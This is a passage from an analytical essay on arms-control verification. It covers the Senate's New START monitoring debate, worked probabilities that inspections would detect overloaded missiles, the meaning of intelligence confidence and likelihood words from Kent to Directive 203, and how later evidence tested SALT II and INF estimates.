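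In November 2009 Dianne Feinstein, the California Democrat who chaired the Intelligence Committee, told the negotiators in Geneva that it would be hard to get 67 senators to agree that the sky was blue, and that the treaty would need strong monitoring provisions. On 15 December 2010 she told the Senate that the intelligence agencies could monitor Russian activities under the treaty effectively, that the treaty would improve what they knew about Russian forces, and that rejecting it would harm the United States. To support the second point, she quoted James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who had said when asked about ratification that from an intelligence perspective alone, "We're better off with it."

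Christopher Bond, a Missouri Republican and the committee's vice chair, had read the same intelligence and heard from the same agencies. In November he told the Senate there was "no doubt in my mind" that the United States could not reliably verify the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

The two senators disagreed less about the facts than these statements suggest. Feinstein was judging how well the whole treaty could be monitored, including missiles, bombers and bases, while Bond was judging only the warhead limit. Clapper's remark compared the treaty with having none, and did not address whether the agencies could monitor that limit. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, whose majority supported the treaty, conceded that it would "still be difficult to determine with certainty" how many deployed warheads Russia had. But it found the treaty effectively verifiable because it used Nitze's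 standard, which was whether militarily significant cheating could be detected in time to respond.

### Why satellites could not count the warheads

A missile's warheads sit under a cover at its tip, and the missile is usually in a silo, a submarine or a closed canister. A missile with one warhead can look the same from above as one with six.

START had largely avoided this problem by assigning a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. The warhead count then came from multiplication:

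warheads counted under START = missiles of each type × warheads assigned to that type, added up over all types

If Russia had 50 missiles of a type assigned ten warheads each, START counted 500 warheads, however many the missiles carried. Analysts could check that count with satellites and telemetry. START also banned flight tests with more warheads than the assigned number.

New START dropped the fixed numbers and counted the warheads actually on each missile. Either country could now put one warhead on one missile and six on another of the same type. This suited the United States, which planned to deploy many of its missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry. The new count was closer to what the treaty was supposed to limit, but harder to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Responding to Senator Bond on New START*, a reply to Bond's speech, describes the old method as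 a substitute for a substitute, because START counted launchers to represent missiles and missiles to represent warheads. The result was precise but might differ from the real number of warheads by a third.

Bond preferred the old method because it needed little Russian cooperation. Russia had obstructed some warhead inspections under START by using covers that made the warheads hard to count. Bond argued that this had been tolerable only because satellites could check the START limit without the inspections. Under New START, the inspections would be the main evidence. The negotiators tried to prevent this from happening again by requiring each side to show the other any new hard cover, and let inspectors measure it, before using it in an inspection.

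Critics outside the Senate, including Paula DeSutter, a former State Department assistant secretary for verification, made a wider case against the monitoring provisions. DeSutter (2010) argued in *Verification and the New START Treaty* that the United States would know significantly less about Russian missiles than under START. New START did not require the two countries to exchange telemetry from missile tests, although they could agree to share it for up to five tests a year. Permanent inspectors would not return to the missile plant at Votkinsk. Instead, Russia would give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left a factory, and every missile would have its own serial number. DeSutter was probably right that analysts would learn less about what new missiles could do. But New START did not limit what a missile could carry, so telemetry was no longer necessary for checking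 compliance with the treaty's limits.

The Heritage Foundation's *New START* (2010) argued that monitoring needed to become more reliable as the number of warheads fell. A hundred hidden warheads would be less than 2 percent of START's limit of 6,000 but more than 6 percent of New START's limit of 1,550.

### What ten inspections a year could show

New START allowed 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. The American team first named the base it wanted to visit. Within an hour, Russia had to stop moving missiles and other large items out of that base. After the team arrived, Russian officers said how many warheads were on each missile there. The team then picked one missile and counted its warheads.

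Bond objected that ten inspections a year would sample only 2 to 3 percent of the Russian force. This is a small fraction, but the chance of catching a cheater depends mainly on how many missiles the inspectors check and what share of the force is overloaded. Suppose Russia has 400 missiles and has secretly put extra warheads on 20 of them. Inspectors pick ten different missiles at random during the year. The chance that all ten are honest is:

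380/400 × 379/399 × … × 371/391 ≈ 0.595

The inspectors therefore have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in a year. If they make a fresh random selection each year and the number of overloaded missiles stays the same, the chance of finding none in ten years is 0.595¹⁰, or about 0.006, so the chance of finding at least one is more than 99 percent.

The size of the force hardly changes the chance of detection. If 5 percent of the missiles are overloaded, ten inspections have about a 42 percent chance of finding one in a force of 100 and a 40 percent chance in a force of 10,000. The Federation of American Scientists made the same point in its reply to Bond, using larger violations, and calculated that ten inspections would catch cheating on 10 percent of the missiles about two times in three and on 20 percent about nine times in ten.

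Small violations are much harder to find. The table uses the same force of 400 and assumes five extra warheads on each overloaded missile.

| Overloaded missiles | Extra warheads | Chance of finding at least one in a year | In three years | In ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 10% | 26% | 64% |
| 20 | 100 | 40% | 79% | Over 99% |
| 40 | 200 | 66% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

Russia might have hidden 20 extra warheads for years, but they would have put it little more than 1 percent over the limit. The inspections were therefore most likely to miss the least important violations, as supporters of the test ban had said of small nuclear tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes a later finding that Russia may have exceeded the limit by a small number in parts of 2024.

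These percentages assume that every missile is equally likely to be chosen. In practice, inspectors would pick a base first, and some submarines and mobile missiles would be away on patrol that day. A careful cheater would put the extra warheads on the missiles that were away. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought this would be hard to keep up, because submarines and mobile launchers need maintenance and their crews need training. Inspectors could also notice from the serial numbers that certain missiles were always missing.

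The example also assumes that all ten visits go to missile bases, although some would go to bomber bases, and that covers never hide a warhead. Both assumptions make the inspections look more effective than they would be. But the example leaves out other intelligence that might direct inspectors to a suspicious base, which would improve their chances.

The example also assumes that Russian officers lie about the overloaded missiles. They might instead tell the truth at each base while Russia declares too low a total for the country. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that the regular data exchanges would show how many warheads were on which missiles. But according to the Foreign Relations Committee, the exchanges would give only totals for each type of missile, and Russia would give the number on each missile only at the base under inspection. The Americans could still add up the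 numbers from each base over several visits and compare them with the declared total. To hide a large excess, Russia would have to either lie at some bases and risk inspectors choosing an overloaded missile, or keep moving warheads between visits.

### What one overloaded missile would prove

Bond's better argument was that finding a missile with more warheads than Russia had declared would not prove that Russia had exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,550 in total. The declaration would be false and suspicious, but if Russia had declared 1,500 warheads and one missile carried five more than declared, the total might be 1,505, which was still allowed. Russia could also call the discrepancy a clerical mistake.

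Inspectors who found one overloaded missile could not tell whether it was an isolated error or part of a huge violation. If one of ten randomly chosen missiles is overloaded, a standard 95 percent confidence range for a force of 400 runs from one overloaded missile to more than 170. If each carried five extra warheads, the total excess would be from 5 to more than 850 warheads.

Under START, a single missile with more warheads than the number assigned to its type would have violated the treaty, just as a single SS-20 would have violated the INF Treaty after the destruction of those missiles was complete. New START had no such limit for individual missiles. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee accepted most of Bond's reasoning on this point. It thought it would be reasonable to infer deliberate deceit if a missile carried more warheads than Russia had declared for any missile of that type.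 But if Russia had declared some missiles with three warheads and others with six, one mismatch would prove little. Several mismatches would make systematic cheating more likely, though still hard to prove.

The committee replied that Russia had to worry about cheating being discovered as well as proved. One false declaration could lead to more inspections at the same base and closer attention from satellites, and the United States could put more warheads on its own missiles. The committee thought that a few years of inspections without problems could give confidence that there was no significant cheating unless Russia was "desperate or profoundly foolish". This judgment is reasonable if a government fears exposure, but less reassuring if it expects to explain away each incident, and Bond thought Russia's compliance record on earlier treaties gave reason to think it would expect to do so.

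### Whether large-scale cheating would matter

The State Department's verification assessment, which Bond quoted, concluded that Russian cheating would have "little if any effect" on the United States' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. American submarines and heavy bombers would be unaffected "by even large-scale cheating".

Russian warheads beyond the treaty limit would add little to the threat that US nuclear forces already faced. Submarines at sea survive because Russia cannot find them, and extra warheads do not help it find them. Bombers on alert can take off before an attack arrives. Missiles in fixed silos are more vulnerable, but Russia could already aim two warheads at each one without breaking the limit of 1,550. The United States planned to keep no more than 420 of these missiles, so this would take at most 840 warheads.

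Gates reached the same conclusion in his letter to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. As Director of Central Intelligence in 1992, he had told senators that the agencies would have difficulty counting Russian warheads. In the letter, he wrote that he and the military chiefs judged Russia unable to achieve "militarily significant cheating or breakout" under New START. He cited the verification measures and the ability of US forces to survive an attack. If Russia tried to gain political advantage by cheating, the United States could put more bombers and submarines on alert and load more warheads onto its missiles.

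Bond asked why a limit was valuable if no amount of cheating would be militarily significant. He also argued that a large violation would be harmful because it would raise tensions between the two countries and create extreme instability. The Washington Times (2010) had reported in July that he was criticising the treaty's verification provisions and the pressure to ratify it before Congress could properly evaluate the intelligence.

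His question exposed a weakness in the State Department's argument. If an extra 500 Russian warheads would make no difference, then cutting the Russian force by 500 would not make the United States much safer from attack either. The assessment showed that the country could tolerate poor monitoring of the limit, but it did not explain the purpose of having one.

General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces, told the Foreign Relations Committee that without the treaty, the United States would have less information for estimating Russian forces and deciding what weapons it needed. It might then build too few weapons or waste money on ones it did not need. Even without an exact warhead count, the treaty would reduce both risks by giving the United States rough knowledge of Russian missiles, bases and plans.

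The limit on American weapons also gave Russia a reason to let American inspectors count its own. The committee thought Russia had probably negotiated mainly to stop the United States from keeping a much larger force than Russia could afford. This argument is a good reply to Bond, but it makes the case for the treaty depend more on the information from inspections than on the limit of 1,550.

The treaty still left a danger of breakout, a rapid move beyond the limits. Bond pointed out that Russia could legally deploy a missile with one warhead, test the same type with six, and store the other five warheads nearby. If it did this with 100 missiles, it could later add 500 warheads, almost a third of the treaty limit. Inspections would find no violation before then, because the preparations would be legal.

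Feinstein did not consider this a credible concern, because Russian forces had been shrinking for a decade and a government that wanted more weapons could withdraw from the treaty. The Foreign Relations Committee added that the United States would have more spare room for warheads on its missiles than Russia, and so could respond in kind. These replies made a breakout look unattractive but relied on judgments about Russian plans and American strength, not on an ability to detect one in advance.

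### Compared with what?

Bond conceded that, "as a general proposition", the United States could monitor Russian forces better with the treaty than without it. But he said the improvement might be insignificant or modest in some important respects, and he gave the details only in his classified letter.

He also said that if the main benefit was more knowledge of Russian forces, a modest agreement on exchanging information could provide it without limiting American weapons. On this view, New START had to be better than the best available substitute, not just better than no agreement.

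The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which supported the treaty, answered that Russia had already rejected something similar. In November 2008 the Bush administration had proposed keeping the warhead limits of the 2002 Moscow Treaty and adding informal transparency measures from START. Russia might still have accepted such an offer in 2011, but Bond gave no reason to expect that.

Five Republicans on the Foreign Relations Committee raised a harder objection in their minority views. START could have been extended for five years, and Senator Richard Lugar had introduced a bill to continue its inspections, but the administration had pursued neither. They did not think the Senate should have to hurry because of the administration's mistakes. The committee majority noted that Russia had not proposed an extension either. The objection is a fair criticism of how the gap between treaties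 arose. It also applies more generally to comparing a treaty with none, because a government that lets an old agreement lapse makes almost any new one look better. But by December 2010 START had been expired for a year, and voting against the new treaty would not restore it.

Some supporters exaggerated how bad the alternative was. Feinstein told senators that if they voted no, "there will be no monitoring". Later in the same speech she acknowledged that the agencies would still need to watch Russian nuclear forces and would use other methods. She cited a press report that they would have to point more satellites at Russia, when those satellites could be supporting American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. Monitoring would therefore continue without the treaty, but it would require more satellites and reveal less. Russia would also be free to hide its missiles from satellites, which New START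 prohibited.

The comparison was strong evidence that the treaty would help the intelligence agencies, but not that it was a good bargain, since almost any agreement with inspections would pass the same test. Senators still had to weigh the extra information against the limits on American forces and the chance that Russia would cheat. Those who accepted the military's assurance that the limits were safe saw little remaining downside, so Clapper's answer was close to decisive for them. It mattered much less to Bond, who thought the treaty forced one-sided American reductions.

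### Yearly certification and the vote

Several senators wanted regular judgments on monitoring after ratification. McCain asked for an annual report on how confident the United States was in Russian compliance. Carl Levin, who chaired the Armed Services Committee and supported the treaty, wanted a yearly assessment of the verification measures for the first five years. According to the Republicans' minority views, Gates had acknowledged that the ability to monitor the treaty would decline over time, so a single estimate from 2010 could become too optimistic.

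The Senate responded with the second condition in its resolution of ratification, which the Congressional Record prints in full. Before the treaty took effect, and every year afterwards, the president had to certify that US national technical means and the treaty's own measures were together sufficient to ensure "effective monitoring of Russian compliance" and to give timely warning if Russia prepared to break out of the limits. Every certification after the first had to come with a report on how the government would use its satellites, other collection systems and analysts. The first report had to include a long-term monitoring plan, which later reports had to update. The reports could be secret.

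This went further than the promises of money that senators had obtained for the INF Treaty, because the government would have to defend its monitoring every year. A separate condition required an annual report on whether Russia was complying, which kept what the agencies could see separate from what Russia had done. The president had to inform the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees immediately if he determined, after consulting the DNI, that Russia intended to break out of the treaty.

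But the certification had weaknesses. The president, who had an interest in keeping the treaty, would decide whether monitoring was sufficient. The condition did not define "effective", require the DNI to agree, or require the president to publish the agencies' confidence grades. It also did not specify what would happen if the president could not certify. The certification would make it harder to hide neglect of the satellites from the Senate, but it would not settle a disagreement like the one between Feinstein and Bond.

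The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26, six more than the two-thirds it needed. Thirteen Republicans voted in favour, including Bob Corker and Johnny Isakson, two of the seven senators who had complained in June that they had not received the NIE. The other five voted against it, as did McCain. Bond was absent.

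## What high, moderate and low confidence tell a senator

Senators who held the four views needed different information, and they could not all get it from a one-word monitoring grade such as "moderate." Those who cared mainly about significant cheating wanted to know how much the other side could hide before anyone noticed. Jesse Helms wanted to know how far off the count of SS-20s might be. Shelby asked about the chance of catching the smallest banned explosion, and Feinstein asked how much better the agencies could monitor Russia with a treaty than without one.

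In October 1979 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence explained in a footnote that its grades for monitoring SALT II, "high", "high moderate", "moderate" and "low", described monitoring uncertainties, in terms of either quantitative measures or probabilities of detection. The grades did "not suggest the military significance" of those uncertainties, so "low confidence" did not mean that cheating would be dangerous. But the grades were still ambiguous. High confidence in monitoring a limit on the number of launchers might have meant that the count would be wrong by only a few, or that analysts would probably notice an illegal one.

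### Four meanings of one word

The chance of detecting a violation depends on its size and the period considered. In the New START example, a year of inspections had a 10 percent chance of detecting a violation involving four overloaded missiles and a 66 percent chance of detecting one involving 40. An analyst who gave the warhead limit a single confidence grade would have to choose which case to grade.

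The error range of a count is a number of weapons. Suppose analysts count 1,000 launchers and could be wrong by 50 either way. They can be sure that the other side is within a treaty limit of 1,200, but with the same count they cannot tell whether it is within a limit of 1,000.

Quality of evidence is about how analysts know what they know. A photograph of a missile silo is better evidence than a photograph of a shed that analysts assume contains an SS-20. Analysts could also have strong evidence that their chance of detecting a muffled one-ton nuclear test was low, because seismologists understood why they might miss it.

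How much it matters that monitors miss something depends on the treaty and the military balance. Ten hidden missiles would have mattered little under SALT II, but any hidden missile would have violated the INF Treaty's complete ban. The 1979 footnote excluded this question from the confidence grades, although Turner's letter to Church had included it two months earlier.

### How "most aspects" covered the weak provisions

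A summary can leave out the areas where confidence is lower. In 1992, the DCI said that the agencies could monitor "most aspects" of START well. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence agreed, but immediately told senators that confidence was less than high for mobile missiles that were not deployed, the number of warheads that some missiles actually carried, and some of the rules on cruise missiles and the bombers that carried them.

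A government that wants to cheat will look for the provision where it is least likely to get caught, but the phrase "most aspects" counts provisions as if all were equally likely to be broken. Suppose a treaty has 20 limits, and monitors have a 95 percent chance of detecting a violation of 18 of them and a 10 percent chance for the other two. The average chance of detection is 86.5 percent, but a cheater who knows which limits are weak faces only a 10 percent chance of being caught.

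The ability to monitor undeployed mobile missiles was "questionable," which is worse than "less than high" suggests. American negotiators had wanted to station inspectors at the plants that made solid-fuel rocket motors, but gave this up in return for Soviet concessions on the B-1 and B-2 bombers. The chief negotiator acknowledged that giving it up reduced confidence that no one was building extra missiles at undeclared sites.

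A senator who heard only that the agencies could count START's warheads with high confidence would also have misunderstood what they were counting. The high confidence applied to the number of warheads credited to each type of missile, not to the number on a particular missile.

The weak provisions did not all matter equally, so senators needed more than the confidence grades to decide which weaknesses they could accept. The United States had knowingly accepted low confidence about the range and arming of cruise missiles on bombers, partly to protect its own bombers from intrusive inspections. The Joint Staff thought cheating there posed little risk, because bombers and cruise missiles fly too slowly to be much use in a surprise attack. The DCI and the committee found the possibility that mobile missiles might be built secretly "particularly worrisome", although the Joint Chiefs saw little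 military incentive to build them.

### What finding nothing would show

A detection chance also tells a senator how reassuring it will be if the monitors find no violation. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other side will cheat. In 100 such cases, 20 governments would cheat and 80 would comply. If monitors catch cheating 90 percent of the time, they catch 18 of the 20 and miss two. They therefore find nothing in 82 cases, and in two of those the government is cheating, which is about 2 percent. In general:

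chance of cheating after finding nothing = p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the chance of cheating is 20 percent before any monitoring, and monitoring then finds no violation. If monitoring had a 50 percent chance of detecting cheating, the chance of cheating falls to 11 percent. If it had only a 10 percent chance, the chance of cheating falls only to 18 percent, so years without a reported violation would be weak evidence of compliance unless the chance of detection built up over time.

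Monitors can also raise false alarms, as the CIA did over Novaya Zemlya in 1997. If they wrongly reported violations by 10 percent of the 80 honest governments, they would raise eight false alarms.

| Chance of detecting cheating | Chance of cheating if monitors find nothing (no false alarms) | Chance of cheating if monitors find nothing (10% false alarms) | Chance of cheating after an alarm (10% false alarms) |
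|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 3% | 69% |
| 50% | 11% | 12% | 56% |
| 10% | 18% | 20% | 20% |

False alarms make an alarm much weaker evidence of cheating, but they hardly change what a senator should conclude when monitors find nothing. In the bottom row, monitors raise an alarm equally often whether or not the other side is cheating, so the senator learns nothing from an alarm or from its absence. Alarms are also less convincing when cheating is rare. If the initial chance of cheating is 5 percent instead of 20, an alarm from monitors who detect 90 percent of cheating raises it only to 32 percent.

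The starting chance of cheating is a judgment about the other government, and senators can reasonably disagree about it. Suppose monitoring has a 50 percent chance of detecting cheating and gives no false alarms. If monitors find nothing, two senators who both use that grade correctly can still reach different answers, because one who started at 5 percent ends below 3 percent and one who started at 50 percent ends at 33 percent. The Intelligence Committee was more comfortable with START after the Soviet collapse because it thought cheating had become less likely.

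The calculation is too optimistic in one respect. It assumes that governments cheat equally often whether or not detection is likely, but a careful government would cheat mainly where monitoring was weak. The senator should therefore use the chance of detecting the violation that the other side would probably choose.

### Kent's attempt to fix the words

Intelligence officers had worried about such vocabulary long before SALT. Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that an NIE of March 1951 called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds the phrase meant, Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimates, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind,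 and their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first attached odds to 11 phrases. They decided that intelligence was too inexact for such fine distinctions and settled on five bands. They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted to ban phrases such as "serious possibility".

Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that he was giving language a false precision. Kent gave up on printing the chart in every estimate and tried to persuade people individually. His own article was slightly inconsistent, since the chart put "probably not" at about 30 percent but he told readers that "unlikely", which he listed as a synonym, meant about 25 percent. The chart also had no phrase for a 15 percent chance.

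Wark's survey *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's article, found general agreement on "probable" but much disagreement about other terms. In January 1976, according to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency began using percentages to express likelihood in two of its major product lines, as an experiment. A 2019 paper from the US National Intelligence University says the experiment also used letters to show how much analysts trusted their sources. The experiment separated the likelihood of a judgment from the quality of its evidence three years before the SALT II report, but the agency dropped it.

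### The current rules

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets the present rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Its text, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), divides likelihood into seven bands. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, a web page about the directive, dates its latest approval to June 2023. The two scales do not match:

| Directive 203 | Range | Closest phrase in Kent's chart | Range |
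|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | None | – |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | None | – |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

A 90 percent chance was "almost certain" for Kent but is only "very likely" under Directive 203.

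The directive treats confidence separately from likelihood, as the analyst's trust in the basis for a judgment. It bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst might write that the United States is very unlikely to find a single hidden missile within a year, and then add, "We have high confidence in this judgment." Under the definition in the 1979 footnote, the same missile would be graded low confidence, because the chance of detecting it is low. A senator comparing an old treaty report with a new one could therefore take "high confidence" to mean nearly the opposite of what the analyst intended.

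Directive 203 does not define high, moderate or low confidence. The National Intelligence University paper found that agencies used different criteria. All the agencies emphasised the quality of sources, but some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most intelligence products seemed to default to "moderate". Senior officials had complained of confusion when likelihood and confidence appeared together, and the rule separating the two did not end the confusion. The paper asked readers whether the agencies should reinforce the confidence levels, refine them, replace them or do nothing.

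Even experts disagree about which combinations of likelihood and confidence make sense. The paper gives an invented example, which it calls nonsensical, in which analysts are almost certain that one country will invade another but have low confidence in this judgment. Yet *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) describes a real case much like it. In 2007 the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a Syrian nuclear reactor was surely part of a weapons programme. But analysts could not find the rest of the programme, so Hayden gave the judgment only low confidence. Bush decided not to attack the reactor, partly because of that low confidence.

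Friedman and Zeckhauser would have analysts replace the single confidence level with separate statements of how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable experts disagree, and how much further investigation might change the answer. They tested these ideas by giving 223 national security professionals at the US National War College hypothetical decisions about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a terrorist threat. The likelihood, the amount of disagreement and the prospect of new information each affected support for acting. The effect of the evidence's reliability narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The prospect of new information mattered most when participants decided whether to wait.

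That last item would have been useful to senators. Delaying the INF debate in 1988 to clarify inspection rights was worthwhile because negotiators could settle that question in weeks. Waiting that long would probably not have shown how many SS-20s were in storage.

### How readers and officials use the words

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), which tests how AI language models interpret probability words, cites a synthesis of 20 studies covering 52 such expressions. On average, different populations interpreted most of them similarly. The main exception was "possible", which supports Kent's decision to give that word special treatment. But individual interpretations vary widely, so senators voting on the same treaty may understand the same word differently.

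Professionals also vary in how they interpret probability words. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), 19 professional avalanche forecasters gave "likely" values from 8 to 64 on a scale of 100.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports the most direct test of Directive 203's terms. In it, 924 members of the public, more than half of them Australian, read eight statements from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writers had in mind. The study measured how far each range overlapped with the official one. For example, if a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent, that range and the official 5 to 20 percent would share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53 percent.

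The average overlap was 32 percent when readers saw only the words and 66 percent when the official range followed in brackets. A link to a table of definitions and a pop-up box helped much less. A glossary at the front of an NIE may therefore do little for a senator who does not turn back to it. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), 1,202 participants similarly understood numbers, with or without words, better than words alone.

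Officials also misjudge how often they are right. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries, all NATO allies or partners. Statements they rated 90 percent likely were true only 57 percent of the time. Some participants used the US intelligence agencies' recommended words instead of percentages, and 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Under Directive 203, that figure should be 1 to 5 percent.

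These were quick survey answers, mostly about facts that participants could not look up, so they do not show that 32 percent of the firmest judgments in an NIE are wrong. Friedman cites a study in which 1,514 real Canadian intelligence forecasts were, if anything, too cautious. But the survey does show that clear language cannot correct a bad judgment. Two minutes of reading about earlier participants' overconfidence improved accuracy with less effort than any new vocabulary could.

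Friedman also found that the wording of a question affected the answer. When half the participants judged one statement and half judged its opposite, the two average probabilities added up to 110 percent instead of 100. Analysts might therefore give a more hopeful answer when asked how likely they are to detect a violation than when asked how likely they are to miss it, so a senator could ask both questions.

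### Words or numbers

The best argument for numbers is that a senator can calculate with them. The updating example and the calculation of whether a weapon would escape notice at each stage from testing to deployment both require a probability of detection. In the four experiments of *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, people averaged and multiplied probabilities less accurately when they were given words instead of numbers, and the result held for intelligence analysts too. Ranges such as 0.70 to 0.80 did not help with the arithmetic, so the bands in Directive 203 would not fully solve the problem.

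Words also give the writer more room to persuade. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, paired 500 people who knew the probability of an event with 500 who had to guess it from a message. Senders who wanted an accurate guess chose words over numbers 14 percent of the time. When the researchers paid senders to push the guess up or down, that share rose by 25 percentage points, and it rose by 29 points in a second experiment, in which academic researchers described study results to government policymakers. In the first experiment, when senders had a motive to persuade, readers' guesses were off by an average of 26 points after messages in words and 13 points after messages in numbers. Telling readers about the senders' motives barely helped. Senators know that an administration wants its treaty approved, but this finding suggests that they may not discount its language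 enough.

Stating a probability in words rather than numbers can affect decisions even when readers understand the words correctly. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) offered 200 people in Britain lottery tickets with the chances of winning given in words or in numbers. For medium and high chances, participants who saw words valued their tickets less than those who saw numbers, even if they had translated the words into the intended numbers. A senator might likewise give less weight to a "likely" detection than to a 75 percent chance of one, though people may judge treaties differently from lottery tickets.

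The evidence on whether numbers work better than words is mixed. *The Metacognitive Sensitivity of Verbal Expressions of Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* (2026) found that people's verbal expressions of confidence separated their correct choices from their mistakes more reliably than their numbers did. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that numbers did not consistently make forecasters more credible. It also found that words conveyed an implied recommendation more clearly than they conveyed a probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly. That might be a reason for a poet in Kent's sense to prefer words, but an intelligence agency is supposed to stay neutral on a treaty, so for the agency it is a reason to use numbers.

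A more serious objection is that a number may look more scientific than the evidence warrants. Nobody has a long series of similar treaties to use in calculating the chance of finding a hidden missile force, and the other side can change its methods after the estimate is finished. But an analyst who chooses "moderate" is still guessing at that chance, in a form that is harder to question. Analysts could meet much of the objection by naming the violation and the period, giving a best estimate with a range, and explaining the evidence separately. An estimate such as "about a 40 percent chance, and perhaps 20 to 60, of finding 100 hidden missiles within two years" is still uncertain, but the military can judge whether 100 missiles matter and a senator can ask what would narrow the range.

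Secrecy is a better reason to keep some numbers out of public reports. A published 45 percent chance of detection might deter a government that considered it a high risk, as Warnke expected of Soviet planners. But if a public report gave a particular hiding method a 5 percent chance of detection, a cheater would know to try it. The agencies could still give such figures to senators in the classified report.

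## How the judgments compare with what was learned later

Senators who rely on a monitoring estimate also need to know whether earlier ones were right. The Senate tried to find out in 1992, when it approved START, by requiring the president to list Soviet violations of the main arms treaties and acts of compliance, and to compare their military significance. The resulting report, which appeared in March 1993, was disappointing, according to the physicist David Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*. The president's report had 11 pages on violations, just over two on compliance and about one on the comparison. Its assessment of the INF Treaty was a single sentence saying that the treaty's achievements had, on balance, strengthened Western security. Hafemeister had worked for the committee that asked for the report and was hardly neutral, but the page counts support his complaint.

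Anyone checking the estimates therefore has to piece together inspectors' counts, government accusations, admissions and seismic data.

### SALT II and the violation reports of the 1980s

In 1979 the Senate Intelligence Committee expected the intelligence agencies to count launchers well but to have more trouble assessing the qualities of weapons. Most later disputes fitted that forecast. In January 1984 President Reagan sent Congress the first of several reports accusing the Soviet Union of breaking arms agreements, including SALT II. That treaty was never ratified, but both countries had said they would respect it.

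One accusation concerned the SS-16, a mobile long-range missile that SALT II banned. It shared two of its three stages with the SS-20, so analysts could easily confuse them. Reagan called Soviet activity at Plesetsk, a missile test site in the north, a "probable violation" of the ban, but conceded that the evidence was somewhat ambiguous. In December 1985 the administration reported that the Soviet Union had probably removed the SS-16 equipment. Some Russian accounts published after the Cold War describe SS-16 units on duty at Plesetsk from 1976. If those accounts are right, the suspicion was justified, but inspectors never counted the missiles. Analysts could suspect a deployment but couldn't measure its size, which is roughly what one should expect when confidence in monitoring a mobile missile is moderate or low.

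The agencies did better with the SS-25. They observed its flight tests in 1983, and by January 1984 Reagan was accusing Moscow of testing a second new type of missile when SALT II allowed only one. This supports Harold Brown's claim that the Soviet Union could not develop and deploy a new intercontinental missile unnoticed. The case also confirms that the rule on new types was hard to enforce. Moscow called the SS-25 a permitted update of the SS-13, a missile from the 1960s, and the dispute depended on small differences in weight and payload. Hafemeister counted the SS-25 among the clear-cut violations but did not assess its military significance.

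The other clear-cut violation was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward. The United States found this one by satellite in 1983, far inland and still under construction. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted that it broke the treaty. Hafemeister judged it militarily insignificant because it could have done little to help shoot down American missiles.

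A third charge was wrong. In 1987 the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had "likely" tested above the 150-kiloton limit. The rock under the Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, and analysts' correction for this difference was much too small. By the formula used in the test ban debate, a correction too low by even 0.1 magnitude units would make a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 204 kilotons.

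Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalled that six agencies had split evenly on whether a violation was probable. The CIA, the State Department and the Energy Department did not think so, while the arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs and the Office of the Secretary of Defense did. Reagan sided with the second group. In 1988 American instruments measured the shock wave of an explosion at the Soviet site directly, and in 1990 President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge. The CIA had been right to doubt the published accusation. Hafemeister believed that the administration had wanted to relieve the pressure for a complete test ban.

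### The SS-20 count

The Soviet Union destroyed 654 SS-20s under the INF Treaty. American inspectors watched the last one being destroyed at Kapustin Yar in May 1991, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history of the US inspection agency. If 654 was the true total, the CIA's early 1988 estimate of 700 was 7 percent too high, the draft NIE's 950 was 45 percent too high, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's 1,000 to 1,200 was 53 to 83 percent too high. The CIA had seen the Soviet declaration before settling on 700, so its 1987 estimate of 550 to 600, which was 8 to 16 percent too low, is a fairer test.

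The Soviet Union also destroyed 509 SS-20 launchers. Allotting one missile to each launcher leaves 145 spares, or about two for every seven launchers. The higher estimates had assumed at least one spare per launcher.

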